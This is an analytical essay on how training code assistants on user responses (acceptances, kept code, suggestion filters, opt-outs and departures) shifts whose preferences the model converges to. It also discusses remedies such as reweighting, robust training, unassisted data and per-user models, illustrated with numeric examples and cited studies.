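If a company gives every displayed suggestion the same weight, a user who sees many suggestions can influence the model as much as a more selective user who sees few. If the 17-fold gap in token use at Cursor also held for suggestions shown, a heavy user who accepts B 5 percentage points more often than A would have as much influence as a light user who accepts B 85 points more often.

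## How filters, departures and data policies remove selective users

Selective users can influence a model trained on acceptances only while they see its suggestions and the company is allowed to use their responses. Many assistants hide suggestions that a user seems unlikely to accept, so people who reject many suggestions can drop out of the training data. More accepting users may then determine what the model suggests, even where selective users would otherwise have outweighed them. Departures and data policies can have the same effect, though it is less clear which users they remove.

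### Filters that predict rejection

Copilot had such a filter by 2022. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar examined the code of Copilot's editor extension to work out how the tool operated. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of this work, Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last characters before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It showed nothing when the score was below 15 percent. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

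Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, designed a more elaborate filter and tested it on two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Before the assistant generates anything, a first model estimates from the code and the programmer's recent behavior whether a suggestion would be welcome. If that estimate is too uncertain, the assistant generates the suggestion, and a second model also considers the suggestion's content. The inputs include the programmer's identity and last five actions, so someone who has just rejected 30 suggestions may not get another. GitHub later added a minimal version of this filter to Copilot.

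A third filter, CSAP, relies mainly on the developer's history. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* describes how researchers built it from about 66,000 interactions at a large technology company, involving 113 developers and 12 projects. CSAP has 12 inputs, such as the share of suggestions the developer accepted over the previous seven days, and none of them describes the suggestion the developer is about to see.

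CSAP correctly predicted 97.3 percent of the decisions in its test data, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90 percent of the time, because the reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten. Without the developer's past acceptance ratio, accuracy fell to 90.8 percent, and only the editor version mattered more.

On the same data, CSAP would have hidden about 90 percent of suggestions, including 14 percent of those that developers accepted. These hidden acceptances probably came disproportionately from developers who rarely accept, because a low past acceptance ratio makes CSAP more likely to hide a suggestion.

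The researchers tested CSAP only on past logs, and the company's working filter uses simpler measures, such as the number of lines before the cursor. In real use, CSAP could hide suggestions from a developer indefinitely. The past ratio divides accepted suggestions by all suggestions the assistant generated. If hidden suggestions count as generated, a developer who sees none will have a ratio of zero within a week, which makes the filter more likely to hide the next one.

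### How a filter can reverse the outcome

Take the earlier 60/40 example, in which novices mildly prefer convention A, experienced users strongly prefer B, and the company trains only on accepted suggestions. If the model proposes A a share θ of the time, the two groups' acceptance rates are

experienced users: 0.16θ + 0.36(1 − θ) = 0.36 − 0.20θ
novices: 0.35θ + 0.31(1 − θ) = 0.31 + 0.04θ.

This version of the example adds a filter that hides all suggestions from a group whose acceptance rate is below 25 percent, the cutoff in Cursor's simplified reward. Experienced users fall below the cutoff once θ exceeds 0.55, but novices never do. The table shows how often the model proposes A.

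| | Start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 50% | 45% | 28% | 13% |
| With the filter | 60% | 63% | 73% | 83% |
| Without a filter | 60% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

If the model starts at 50 percent A, the filter never hides any suggestions, and B wins as before. If it starts at 60 percent, experienced users would accept only 24 percent of suggestions, so the filter hides all suggestions from them. Only novices' acceptances then enter the data, and because novices accept A slightly more often, A wins. As the model moves further toward A, experienced users become even less likely to accept its suggestions, so the filter keeps hiding them and these users never return to the data.

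The company's acceptance rate would wrongly make a win for A look better than a win for B. The rate approaches 35 percent when A wins, because only novices see suggestions, and 33 percent when B wins. But for every 100 occasions on which the assistant could make a suggestion, users accept 21 when A wins and 33 when B wins.

The result depends on the cutoff. At 15 percent, the figure reported for Copilot, experienced users would never drop out, because they accept at least 16 percent of suggestions whatever the model proposes. At 30 percent, they would drop out whenever θ was above 0.3, and A would win even from an equal start.

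The result also depends on what information the filter uses. A filter that considered each suggestion's content would hide A from experienced users, who accept it 16 percent of the time, but would still show them B. Users can't accept a suggestion they don't see, so A would lose even the few acceptances it gets from this group. Each round would multiply the odds of A by 0.64 instead of 0.83, and B would win faster from any starting point.

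CSAP would be at risk of the first outcome because it ignores the suggestion's content. The inputs that Jackson and colleagues list for Copilot's 2022 filter also concern the user and the surroundings. Ignoring the content makes a filter much less accurate. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the best model in the study by Mozannar and colleagues scored the accepted one higher 80 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a version without information about the suggestion. Letting the model learn about individual programmers raised the figure only from 78 to 79.5 percent, although the model already had their last five actions, which revealed something about them. A company that wants an accurate filter therefore has a reason to choose one that considers the suggestion's content, which is also the less harmful kind.

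If the company trains on all kept code and still records what people write when it shows them nothing, a filter has the opposite effect. Users who see no suggestions can't copy them, so their code reflects only their own preferences. In the earlier two-group example, hiding suggestions from experienced users would reduce their susceptibility from 0.2 to zero and move the stable point from 0.2 to 0.17, even closer to their preference.

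### What filters save, and showing some hidden suggestions anyway

Filters spare people interruptions. Mozannar and colleagues work out when a suggestion is worth the time it takes to check. Under their assumptions, an assistant should not show a suggestion if the chance of acceptance is below

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

Suppose a suggestion appears without delay and takes 5 seconds to check. The programmer then spends 10 seconds editing if they accept it, or 30 seconds writing the code if they reject it. Accepting saves 20 seconds, so the cutoff is 5/20, or 25 percent. These times are illustrative, and Mozannar and colleagues found that even checking time was very hard to predict from their records.

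Their filter could have hidden 25.3 percent of the suggestions that programmers saw, and programmers had rejected 94.7 percent of those it would have hidden. For every 1,000 suggestions, it would have hidden about 240 that programmers rejected and 13 that they accepted. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 529 in every 1,000, including 46 that programmers accepted, about a fifth of all acceptances.

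These figures come from past records. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a filter with too little data on a programmer's kind of work may hide useful suggestions, so they recommend a keyboard shortcut for viewing hidden suggestions. The shortcut would help users who suspect they are missing something, but someone who has rejected nearly every suggestion may have little reason to press it.

The calculation also includes only the current user's time. It leaves out what the company would learn from that user's response, which could improve later suggestions for everyone with similar tastes.

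One remedy is to show a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide. Suppose the company shows 5 percent of them and counts each response 20 times in training, to represent the 95 percent it didn't show. Without a filter, experienced users in the 60/40 example have a pull of 8 toward B, against the novices' 2.4 toward A. Showing only 5 percent reduces the experienced users' pull to 0.4, and counting each response 20 times restores it to 8. B then wins from a start of 60 percent too. Without the extra weight, the company would have to show more than 30 percent of the hidden suggestions for B to win.

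The method would show users few unwanted suggestions. If the assistant generated 115 suggestions a day for an experienced user, roughly what Ziegler and colleagues' figures imply for Copilot, about six would appear and the user would reject four or five. Without a filter, the user would reject about 87. The method would also provide the filter with new data about the people it had excluded and show how many welcome suggestions it was hiding. The main drawback is that a few responses, each counted 20 times, give a noisy estimate of what a group wants, so the method works best with many users.

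Cursor's reinforcement learning includes a weak version of this remedy, because the model tries different actions and may occasionally show a suggestion it would usually withhold. But if the model comes to assign nearly all probability to showing nothing, this will rarely happen.

### Users who leave

Random display can't recover data from people who have stopped using the assistant. Jin and colleagues give a simple example in which departures eliminate a minority. Of two naming conventions, 70 percent of users always want A and 30 percent always want B. No user changes preference or copies the model. The company chooses the θ with the smallest average squared error, which is the share of users who want A.

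The first model therefore has θ = 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. The better-served group then grows at the expense of the other, by a tenth of the difference between the two errors. If p is the share of users who want A, and the company fits each model to the latest population, the rule becomes

new p = p + 0.1(p² − (1 − p)²) = p + 0.1(2p − 1).

Each round therefore increases the distance between p and one half by 20 percent. The majority's share rises from 70 percent to 74, 79, 85, 91 and 99.8 percent over five rounds, and the last of the minority leaves in the sixth. The model is then stable and makes no errors, but only because everyone who wanted something else has left. The average error among remaining users falls from 0.21 to zero, so the company's measurements would show steady improvement.

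An exactly equal split would last, but the slightest advantage would end it. A group that began with 51 percent of the population would make up all of it after 22 rounds.

Researchers had described this danger before the theory of performative prediction existed. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that repeatedly minimizing average error can shrink a minority group and make an initially fair model unfair. In one experiment, crowd workers typed tweets using autocomplete systems trained on a mixture of African American English and Standard American English. The researchers used the workers' satisfaction and willingness to keep using the systems to estimate how the user base would change over repeated rounds. In these estimates, ordinary training kept fewer minority users than a method designed to protect the worst-served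 group. The study did not follow people as they abandoned a real product.

In Jin and colleagues' example, the smaller group leaves, and selectivity plays no part. Selective users are at greater risk if people leave because they reject too many suggestions. In the 60/40 example without a filter, starting from a model that proposes A half the time, novices accept 33 percent of suggestions and experienced users 26 percent. Suppose that after each round, the group with the higher acceptance rate increases its share of the user base by the gap between the two rates, in percentage points.

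Retraining moves the model toward B, but departures now remove the people who prefer B. After five rounds, novices make up 84 percent of users, just over the five-sixths needed for A to win, and the model starts moving back toward A. If users left half as fast, B would win. These rates, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

There is little evidence from real assistants on whether selective users leave sooner. Long-tenure developers at Microsoft were less likely to keep using their assistant, which suggests that experienced users may leave sooner. But tenure is a poor measure of selectivity, and some of those developers may have stopped using the assistant because they were writing less code.

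### Whose data companies may use

Some people keep using an assistant but supply no training data because of their account type or settings. The table summarizes the policies of GitHub and Cursor.

| | May be used for training | Not used for training |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts, unless the user opts out; Microsoft employees | Business and Enterprise accounts; students and teachers; anyone who opts out |
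| Cursor | Users with Privacy Mode off | Users with Privacy Mode on |

GitHub also excludes activity in repositories that belong to enterprise customers, and plans to add data from its own employees. People who opted out of an earlier data-collection setting stay out unless they choose to join. Opting out now stops GitHub from collecting data from then on. The exemption for students and teachers appears in ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

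Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may use code, prompts and editor actions to train its models when Privacy Mode is off. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the mode is on by default for team members, and an administrator can prevent them from turning it off. An employer may therefore decide whether its developers have any influence on the model.

Account type is a poor guide to how experienced a user is, and an even poorer one to how selective they are. The data policies probably remove many professionals, since business accounts belong mostly to people who write code for a living. But GitHub's exemption for students also removes many beginners, and GitHub does use data from Microsoft's employees, who are professionals. Many experienced programmers also pay for their own accounts, and companies employ junior developers.

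Users who read a policy notice and opt out of having their data used for training may be more likely than others to examine suggestions carefully, but this is a guess. A security breach gave Cursor's users another reason to turn on Privacy Mode. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, reported that an attacker had copied records of coding-agent sessions that the company was permitted to use for training. The records came only from sessions with Privacy Mode off and affected fewer than 0.05 percent of the users who didn't use the mode.

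About half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on in 2025, according to a company figure relayed by Willison (2025). That is enough to change which preference wins, depending on which users have it on. In the 60/40 example without a filter, B would still win if half of each group had the mode on. If 80 percent of experienced users and 30 percent of novices had it on, the overall share would again be half, but A would win. Experienced users would still see suggestions, but the model would propose their preferred convention less and less often.

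It also matters how much each of these users works with the assistant. Programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' records saw an average of about 316 suggestions each in two weeks, but an average doesn't show how much individuals differ, and Cursor's token figures suggest they can differ a lot. A few heavy users turning on Privacy Mode could therefore change the training data more than many occasional users doing so.

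## Correcting the balance by reweighting the training data

A company can offset differences in susceptibility by giving more weight in training to code from the users who are easiest to influence, although the instinct is to trust their data less. Choosing the right weights requires estimating susceptibility, and small errors in the estimates matter. The company can avoid estimating it by training on code that people wrote while the assistant hid its suggestions, provided that earlier suggestions haven't already changed their habits.

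### Choosing a target

Every set of weights favors some users, so a company first has to decide where it wants the model to settle. It could aim to give every user's own preference equal weight. In the standard two-group example, experienced users (susceptibility 0.2) always prefer convention B and novices (susceptibility 0.8) always prefer A. Ordinary retraining leads the model to suggest A 20% of the time, while equal weight would raise that to 50%.

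The case for equal weight is strongest where users disagree about taste. Neither naming convention is wrong, and being easy to influence is a poor reason for having less say. Equal weight would also help novices more than it would hurt experienced users. If the model proposed each convention half the time, novices would write their preferred convention 60 percent of the time instead of 36, and experienced users would write theirs 90 percent of the time instead of 96. If the company's only goal were for as much code as possible to match its author's preference, it would go further and always propose A. Novices would then write A every time, and experienced users would still write B 80 percent of the time.

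One argument against reweighting is that people's own preferences can be bad. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, for example, most developers without an AI tool wrote insecure database code. Equal weighting also counts someone who opens the editor once a month as much as someone who uses it all day.

A second target gives more weight to expertise. Experienced programmers have had to maintain old code and may know which habits cause trouble later, and many novices would like to learn from them. But companies have only rough measures of expertise, such as job level or activity on GitHub. Ordinary retraining may already favor experts. In the two-group example, experienced users have four times as much influence as novices. If a company doubled the weight of experienced users' code, they would have eight times as much, and the model would settle at 0.11. To give experienced users twice the influence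 of novices, the company would have to take two-thirds of its training data from novices.

The third target is measured quality. A company could give more weight to code that passes tests, a security scan or review, whoever wrote it. GitHub found that a smaller set of high-quality editing sessions produced better models for next edits than a larger, less curated set. But a test can't distinguish between two names that work equally well. A poor measure can also distort the model, as GitHub realized after optimizing the original Copilot for acceptance.

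A company could combine these targets, using quality where an independent standard exists and equal weight where users differ only in taste. The examples below concern naming, so their target is equal weight.

### Weighting users

The simplest correction is for the company to give every user equal total weight, by dividing the weight of each piece of code by the amount its author supplied. This removes the effect of differences in volume, but not differences in susceptibility. The two groups in the example already supply equal amounts of code, so if they are also equal in number, the stable point stays at 0.2.

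Equalizing the volumes can even increase the error. If novices supplied 54 percent of the code, the model would settle at 0.23, and equalizing would return it to 0.2, further from the target. If each novice supplied 17 times as much code as each experienced user, the model would settle at 0.81. Equalizing would then replace a large error in the novices' favor with one of about the same size in the other direction.

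A user's influence is proportional to data weight times 1 − s, so a company can equalize influence by making each user's weight proportional to

1/(1 − s).

Experienced users get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and novices get 1/0.2 = 5. Novices need four times the weight because they make only a quarter as many independent choices. With these weights, novices make up 80 percent of the training data, and the model settles at 0.5.

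The table applies several weightings to the example. The figures are again illustrative.

| Weighting | Novices' share of the data | Stable point | Gap remaining after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, one vote | 50% | 0.2 | 50% |
| Experienced users count double | 33% | 0.11 | 40% |
| 1/(1 − s) | 80% | 0.5 | 68% |
| 1/(1 − s), with novices' s estimated as 0.7 | 73% | 0.4 | 64% |
| 1/(1 − s), with novices' s estimated as 0.9 | 89% | 0.67 | 73% |

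In the last two rows, the novices' true susceptibility is still 0.8, but the estimate is off by 0.1 in one direction or the other, which moves the stable point by 0.1 or more. The problem gets worse as susceptibility approaches 1. A user at 0.98 would need a weight of 50 and one at 0.99 a weight of 100, although few datasets would be enough to distinguish them. At exactly 1, the user's code contains no trace of their own preference, so no weight can recover it. A company could limit the effect of estimation errors by capping the weights, but some of the imbalance would remain. If no user could count more than twice as much as any other, the model in the example would settle at 0.33.

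Even correct weights slow retraining. Halving the gap takes almost two rounds instead of one, because most of the data now comes from people who copy the model. Unequal weights also make the data less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100,000 examples with these weights are equivalent to about 74,000 with equal weights.

The correction could also look like a failure, because under the example's earlier assumptions about acceptance, moving the model from 0.2 back to 0.5 would lower the overall acceptance rate from 84 to 75 percent. A company that released a new model only if it raised the acceptance rate would reject the correction.

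In other applications, an average can hide the harm that reweighting does. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a standard method that weights people so that an event, such as an illness, appears equally common in two groups. In one version, a minority made up 20 percent of the population and had the event more often than the majority (13.5 percent compared with 10). Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A company that reweights its users' code would also need separate results for each group to see which had gained or lost.

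#### Subtracting the model's influence

Instead of changing the weights, a company could estimate each user's own preference directly. If a share k of a user's kept code follows A, the formula for kept code can be rearranged as

b = (k − sθ)/(1 − s).

When the model proposes A half the time, novices keep A 60 percent of the time. Their own preference for A is therefore (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.2 = 1. The same calculation gives 0 for experienced users, so the next model can go straight to proposing A at a rate of 0.5, midway between the two groups' preferences.

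Subtraction is faster than reweighting, but it is no safer if the estimates are wrong. With the novices' susceptibility estimated as 0.7, repeated subtraction also settles at 0.4. Subtraction is harder to apply to a language model, which learns from whole pieces of text rather than from a single share. The company would have to train the model toward users' code and away from its own proposals at the same time.

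In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried a similar subtraction on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They treat a table of observed ratings as the sum of users' true ratings and ratings that the system induced. They show how to recover the true ratings, up to a scaling factor, from a single snapshot of the observed table, assuming that the system's influence stays limited and that one number describes how readily people follow recommendations.

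In the naming example, assuming the same susceptibility for everyone would not correct the imbalance. If a company used the average of 0.5 for all users and subtracted that much influence, the next model would go straight to the old stable point, where it proposes A 20 percent of the time.

### Why errors don't reveal the imbalance

Many methods for treating groups fairly need no estimate of susceptibility. They give more weight to the group on which the model makes the largest errors. This works when the data reflect what people want, but here the data also reflect what the model led them to write.

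At the stable point of 0.2, experienced users keep A 4 percent of the time and novices 36 percent. The model's rate differs from each by 16 percentage points, so the squared error is 0.16² = 0.0256 for both groups. By this measure the model serves them equally well, even though its rate is 0.8 away from what novices prefer and only 0.2 away from what experienced users prefer.

| At the stable point of 0.2 | Experienced users | Novices |
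|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 0 | 1 |
| Share of A in kept code | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Squared error against kept code | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Squared error against own preference | 0.04 | 0.64 |

When two groups supply equal amounts of code, the model's errors for the two groups are equal because retraining stops only when the pull from each side is the same. The model therefore always ends up midway between the two groups' kept code. The groups' susceptibilities affect where that midpoint is, but not whether the errors are equal.

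The result changes if the company scores the model on each choice, counting A as 1 and B as 0. The average error is then 0.256 for novices and 0.064 for experienced users. But the error is higher for novices mainly because their code mixes the two conventions, which makes each choice harder to predict. The error would also be high for a user who wanted an even mix, even if the model matched that preference exactly.

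*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes the same difficulty in other decisions. In one simulation, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, and its predictions are equally reliable for both sexes when training ends. Lenders then use the predictions and approve more loans for applicants of one sex who were predicted not to buy a home. The loans help some of them buy one, so the model becomes less accurate for that sex, although the applicants themselves have not changed.

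Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging a model against the outcomes that would have occurred under a fixed course of action, such as granting no loan. For a code assistant, the natural equivalent is what the user would have written without suggestions. Lenders can rarely observe what would have happened to an approved applicant without the loan, but an assistant can hide a suggestion and record what the user writes.

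### Training for the worst mix of users

Distributionally robust training is the best-known way to protect groups that a company can't identify. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the actual mix of users. Robust training considers every mix within a set distance of the actual one and chooses the model with the smallest error on whichever of those mixes is worst for it.

Hashimoto and colleagues showed how to reweight the training data without knowing who belongs to which group. A company only needs a lower limit on the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. Training ignores every example whose error is below a threshold. For the rest, it squares the amount by which the error exceeds the threshold, so an example with an error 0.4 above it adds four times as much to the total as one with an error 0.2 above it.

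Hashimoto and colleagues connect this method to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They accept that the objections to Rawls also apply to their method, including the charge of extreme risk aversion. Robust training also has a practical weakness, because strange data that someone submits deliberately can look like data from a neglected minority.

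In an autocomplete experiment based on feedback from 1,000 crowd workers, robust training raised estimated satisfaction among minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the estimated share who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. But the workers had to reproduce assigned tweets, so the suggestions couldn't change what they wrote. The model's errors were therefore a reasonable measure of how badly it suited each group.

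When suggestions change the text, robust training can undo a good correction. Suppose novices supplied 80 percent of the code in the two-group example, so that ordinary retraining settled at 0.5. Robust training that fully protected both groups would target the rate equally far from the rates in each group's kept code, which is 0.2 however much code each group supplies.

If errors were scored on each choice, robust training would settle at 0.5 instead, but it would match the average own preference only by luck. A model that proposes each convention half the time has an error of 0.25 whichever one a user writes, so no mix of users can raise its error. If the novices wanted A only 60 percent of the time, the average own preference would be 0.3, but robust training would still settle at 0.5.

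#### Does robust retraining settle?

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended the theory of performative prediction to robust training. They proved that repeated robust training converges to a single stable point if

ωε < γ/β.

This is the earlier condition for ordinary retraining with the addition of ω, which limits how far the worst mix can move when the actual data move. Here γ and β describe the robust objective instead of the ordinary loss.

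The method was tested on simulated people who changed their features in response to the model. Four-fifths of the data came from one group and a fifth from another, and no simple model could classify both groups well. The table gives accuracy after 30 rounds at a medium strength of response.

| Training | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Robust | 71.0% | 66.0% | 70.1% |

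Ordinary retraining did little better than a coin toss for the minority. Robust retraining raised the minority's accuracy by 12 points but lowered the majority's by almost 19 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal, and a company aiming for high average accuracy would not accept it.

Other researchers doubt that the conditions for convergence hold in practice. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls two of them unrealistic, and Jin and colleagues call them hard to verify. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) measures the distance between mixes differently and proves that two robust methods converge to a stable point under standard conditions, or come close to one when the calculations are approximate.

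Jin and colleagues give an example in which robust retraining never settles. One group always wants the value 1 and another always wants −1. The model outputs a single number, θ, and the group it suits better grows, with the first group making up (1 + θ)/2 of the population.

At first, 40 percent of people want 1 and 60 percent want −1. The first group has the larger errors, and the robust method allows its share to rise to 60 percent in the worst mix. The best fit to that mix is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When the company releases this model, the first group grows to 60 percent of the real population, and the second group then has the larger errors. The worst mix is now 40 percent the first group and 60 percent the second, so the next model is −0.2. After that, the model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever.

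The swing comes from a shortcut in the calculation. Each round finds the mix that was worst for the previous model and fits the new model to it. Robust training as defined above would instead compare models by how each does on the mix that is worst for it. In this example it would choose θ = 0 in the first round, because that model has an error of 1 for both groups, so changing the mix can't make it worse. The population would then split evenly, and the model would stay at zero. The example therefore shows a risk of the shortcut, but it doesn't show that robust training itself must fail.

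#### Weighting by the last round's errors

Jin and colleagues propose a gentler correction. If a group makes up a share p of the data and the previous model had an average error L for it, the group's new weight is proportional to

p(1 + ρL),

where ρ sets the strength of the correction. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary retraining. In the swinging example, a strength of 0.3 takes the model from −0.2 to −0.11, −0.06 and −0.03, so it approaches zero without overshooting.

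Their proof that the method converges requires

ε(1 + (1 + ρM)β/γ) < 1,

where M is the largest possible error. A stronger correction therefore leaves less room for people to respond to the model. If β equals γ and M is 1, the sensitivity ε must be below one-half without a correction and below one-third with ρ = 1. These limits are stricter than the earlier condition for ordinary retraining because the population here also depends on its own previous state. In the swinging example ε is 1, so the condition fails at any strength. The method works there anyway, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

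Jin and colleagues tested the correction in three simulations:

| Data | Groups | How the population responds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 30% near 0.3, 70% near 0.7 | Worse-served group shrinks, but never disappears | Reweighting reduced the gap in errors more than two alternatives that penalize large errors |
| Credit records | Divided by age | Groups shrink or grow, and people adjust their features | All three methods reduced the gap, and a penalty on individual errors seemed to work best |
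| MNIST images of handwritten digits | Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | Groups shrink or grow | All three reduced the gap, but reweighting was unstable at ρ = 0.3 |

In the first two, a stronger correction made the outcome more equal. The proof does not cover the digit classifier, which was a small neural network, and it would not cover a code model either.

The method helps less when departures are harsher. In the earlier example, a 30 percent minority disappears in the sixth round. A correction of strength 5, the largest in the credit simulation, would delay this only until the eighth round, because the majority would have the lower error in every round and keep growing.

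More importantly for a code assistant, the method reweights the data according to errors, not lost preferences. In the naming example, if the company measures error by comparing the model's rate with the code each group keeps, the two groups have equal errors at the stable point of 0.2, so the correction changes nothing at any strength. If the company scored every choice and set ρ to 1, the stable point would rise only to about 0.23.

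#### Outcomes that the company never sees

All these methods also need data from everyone they are meant to protect. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies companies that observe outcomes only for the people they accept. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

In their simplest example, every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a feature that the current model counts against them. A model retrained on all applicants would learn to ignore the feature, while one retrained only on accepted applicants would rely on it as heavily as its settings allow. The two models would differ as much as possible, even though nobody changed their behavior.

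One remedy is to assume a range for each missing outcome and train against the worst case in that range. This keeps the model within a known distance of the stable point that complete data would have produced, and the distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. A company could take a similar approach with users whose suggestions its filter hides, but it would first need some idea of what those users want.

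### Training on code written without suggestions

The naming example has a more direct solution. The company can hide the assistant's suggestions at random, as in the earlier test for influence, and train only on what people write without them. Novices then always write A, and experienced users always write B. If each user counts equally, the next model proposes A half the time. This method reaches the target in one round and doesn't require the company to estimate anyone's susceptibility.

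The company has to train on the unassisted code alone or give it most of the weight. If the assistant hid 10 percent of suggestions and the company simply added the resulting code to its ordinary training data, the model would settle at only 0.25, because copied choices would still make up much of the data.

The company also can't correct the balance just by deleting accepted suggestions, because suggestions can influence the text people write themselves. *Reactive Writers* found that people were more likely to include a topic in their essays when they saw AI suggestions on it, even after the researchers controlled for text that people had accepted directly. The assistant can avoid this influence only by not showing the suggestion.

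Training only on unassisted code discards most of the data. At the earlier estimate of 115 suggestions per user per day, an assistant that hid one in ten would collect only 11 or 12 unassisted examples from each user daily, though that would still add up to a lot of code across thousands of users.

Pinterest, a site where users save images called pins, has tried something close to this. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how the company trained a model to rank recommendations, then found that it couldn't improve on that model by training with newer data. The newer data covered only pins the existing model had ranked highly, so Pinterest began answering a small percentage of requests with a random selection of pins in random order. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on the biased data. To spare its users, the company showed each of them random results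 on only a few requests.

Pinterest's result shows that a small random sample can be more useful than the full record, but its users still chose from what the site displayed. A programmer who sees no suggestion can write anything, including a name the model would never have suggested.

Collecting random data inconveniences users, and some researchers have looked for ways to do without it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a recommender that shows two people similar films and wrongly concludes that they have the same taste. It proposes adjusting the data in a way that provably breaks such loops without random recommendations. Hiding a few suggestions in a code assistant may inconvenience users less than recommending random films does, since a programmer can just keep typing.

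#### When habits carry over

Unassisted code reflects a user's own preference only if the model's influence ends when the suggestions disappear. Suppose half of that influence remains because programmers have become used to the model's style. While suggestions are hidden, the effective susceptibility is then 0.4 for novices and 0.1 for experienced users. A model trained only on this code settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5. If all of the influence remained, the model would settle at 0.2, the same value as if suggestions had never been hidden.

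Some evidence suggests that habits persist. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran a seven-day laboratory experiment on creative tasks and surveyed the participants again 30 days later. Once participants no longer had ChatGPT, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their work remained more alike.

The evidence for code is weaker. *code_transformed* found that single-letter variable names and names ending in a digit, which most language models avoid, were steadily becoming less common on GitHub. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* found longer names with more words in projects with detected traces of language models. Neither study can show whether programmers would go back to their old names without an assistant.

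A company could test whether the model's influence on users' code persists by hiding suggestions from some randomly chosen users for several weeks. If their code gradually moved away from the model's style, the early code would still reflect that influence, and the company could train only on the later code. Those users would lose weeks of help, and even then, a novice who learned to program with an assistant may have no earlier habits to return to.

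## Giving each user a separate or partly separate model

If each user had a separate suggestion model, nobody's choices would shape anyone else's suggestions, and each model would eventually match its user's preference. This would take longest for the people who copy suggestions the most. Real systems often personalize only part of the model, which still favors the users who are hardest to influence. A model that can tell users apart can also learn to treat easily influenced people worse.

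### One model per user

Suppose a company trains a model for each user on nothing but the code that this user keeps. The rule from the example with identical users then applies to each person alone:

next θᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + sᵢθᵢ.

As long as susceptibility is below 1, the only stable point is the user's own preference, bᵢ. In the standard two-group example, where a shared model settles at 0.2, experienced users' models would settle at 0 and novices' at 1. The company wouldn't have to decide how much weight each group deserves.

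Each round still multiplies the gap between a user's model and their preference by their susceptibility, s. Closing 90 percent of the gap takes 2 rounds at a susceptibility of 0.2, 11 at 0.8 and 45 at 0.95. With monthly retraining, the user at 0.95 would wait almost four years, so the people who copy the most also wait the longest for a model that fits them. But their models do move toward their preferences. Starting from 0.5, a novice's separate model goes to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74 over three rounds, whereas the shared model goes to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.24.

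Hardt shows that when feedback is linear, as it is here, two consecutive updates are enough to work out how strong the feedback is and where retraining will settle. The novice's model rises from 0.5 by 0.1 and then by 0.08, so the feedback strength s is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, and the stable point is 0.5 + 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The company could set the model to 1 after the second round instead of waiting for retraining to settle.

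The shortcut works badly for highly susceptible users, who need it most. At a susceptibility of 0.95, the first two steps are 0.025 and 0.02375. If the company measured the last value 0.001 too low, it would estimate the user's preference as 0.78 instead of 1. If it measured the value 0.001 too high, the estimate would be 3, which is impossible for a share. Measuring a share near one half to within about 0.001 takes about 250,000 naming choices, far more than one person makes.

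Separate models also help if the company trains only on accepted suggestions. In the 60/40 example, the shared model eventually stopped proposing convention A, although most users mildly preferred it. A novice's separate model would move toward A, but novices accept A only slightly more often than B, so the model would need 19 rounds to go from proposing A 50 percent of the time to 90 percent. An experienced user's model would start proposing B 90 percent of the time after three rounds. A user who accepts everything would keep the starting model, and a model for someone who wants a mixture of A and B could still stop proposing one of them.

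### Half personal, half pooled

One person rarely writes enough code to train a good model, so a company is more likely to combine personal and pooled data. Let α be the personal share. User i's next model is then

next θᵢ = α × (share of A in user i's kept code) + (1 − α) × (share of A in everyone's kept code).

At the stable point, the user's own preference has a direct weight in that user's model of

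α(1 − sᵢ) / (1 − αsᵢ),

and the pooled code has the rest. With half personal data, the weight is 44 percent for an experienced user and only 17 percent for a novice. Both have the same personal share, but much of the novice's "personal" data consists of copied suggestions.

The table shows where the models settle in the standard example. Like the rest of the example, the figures are illustrative.

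| Personal share | Experienced users' models | Novices' models | Novices keep A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 47% |
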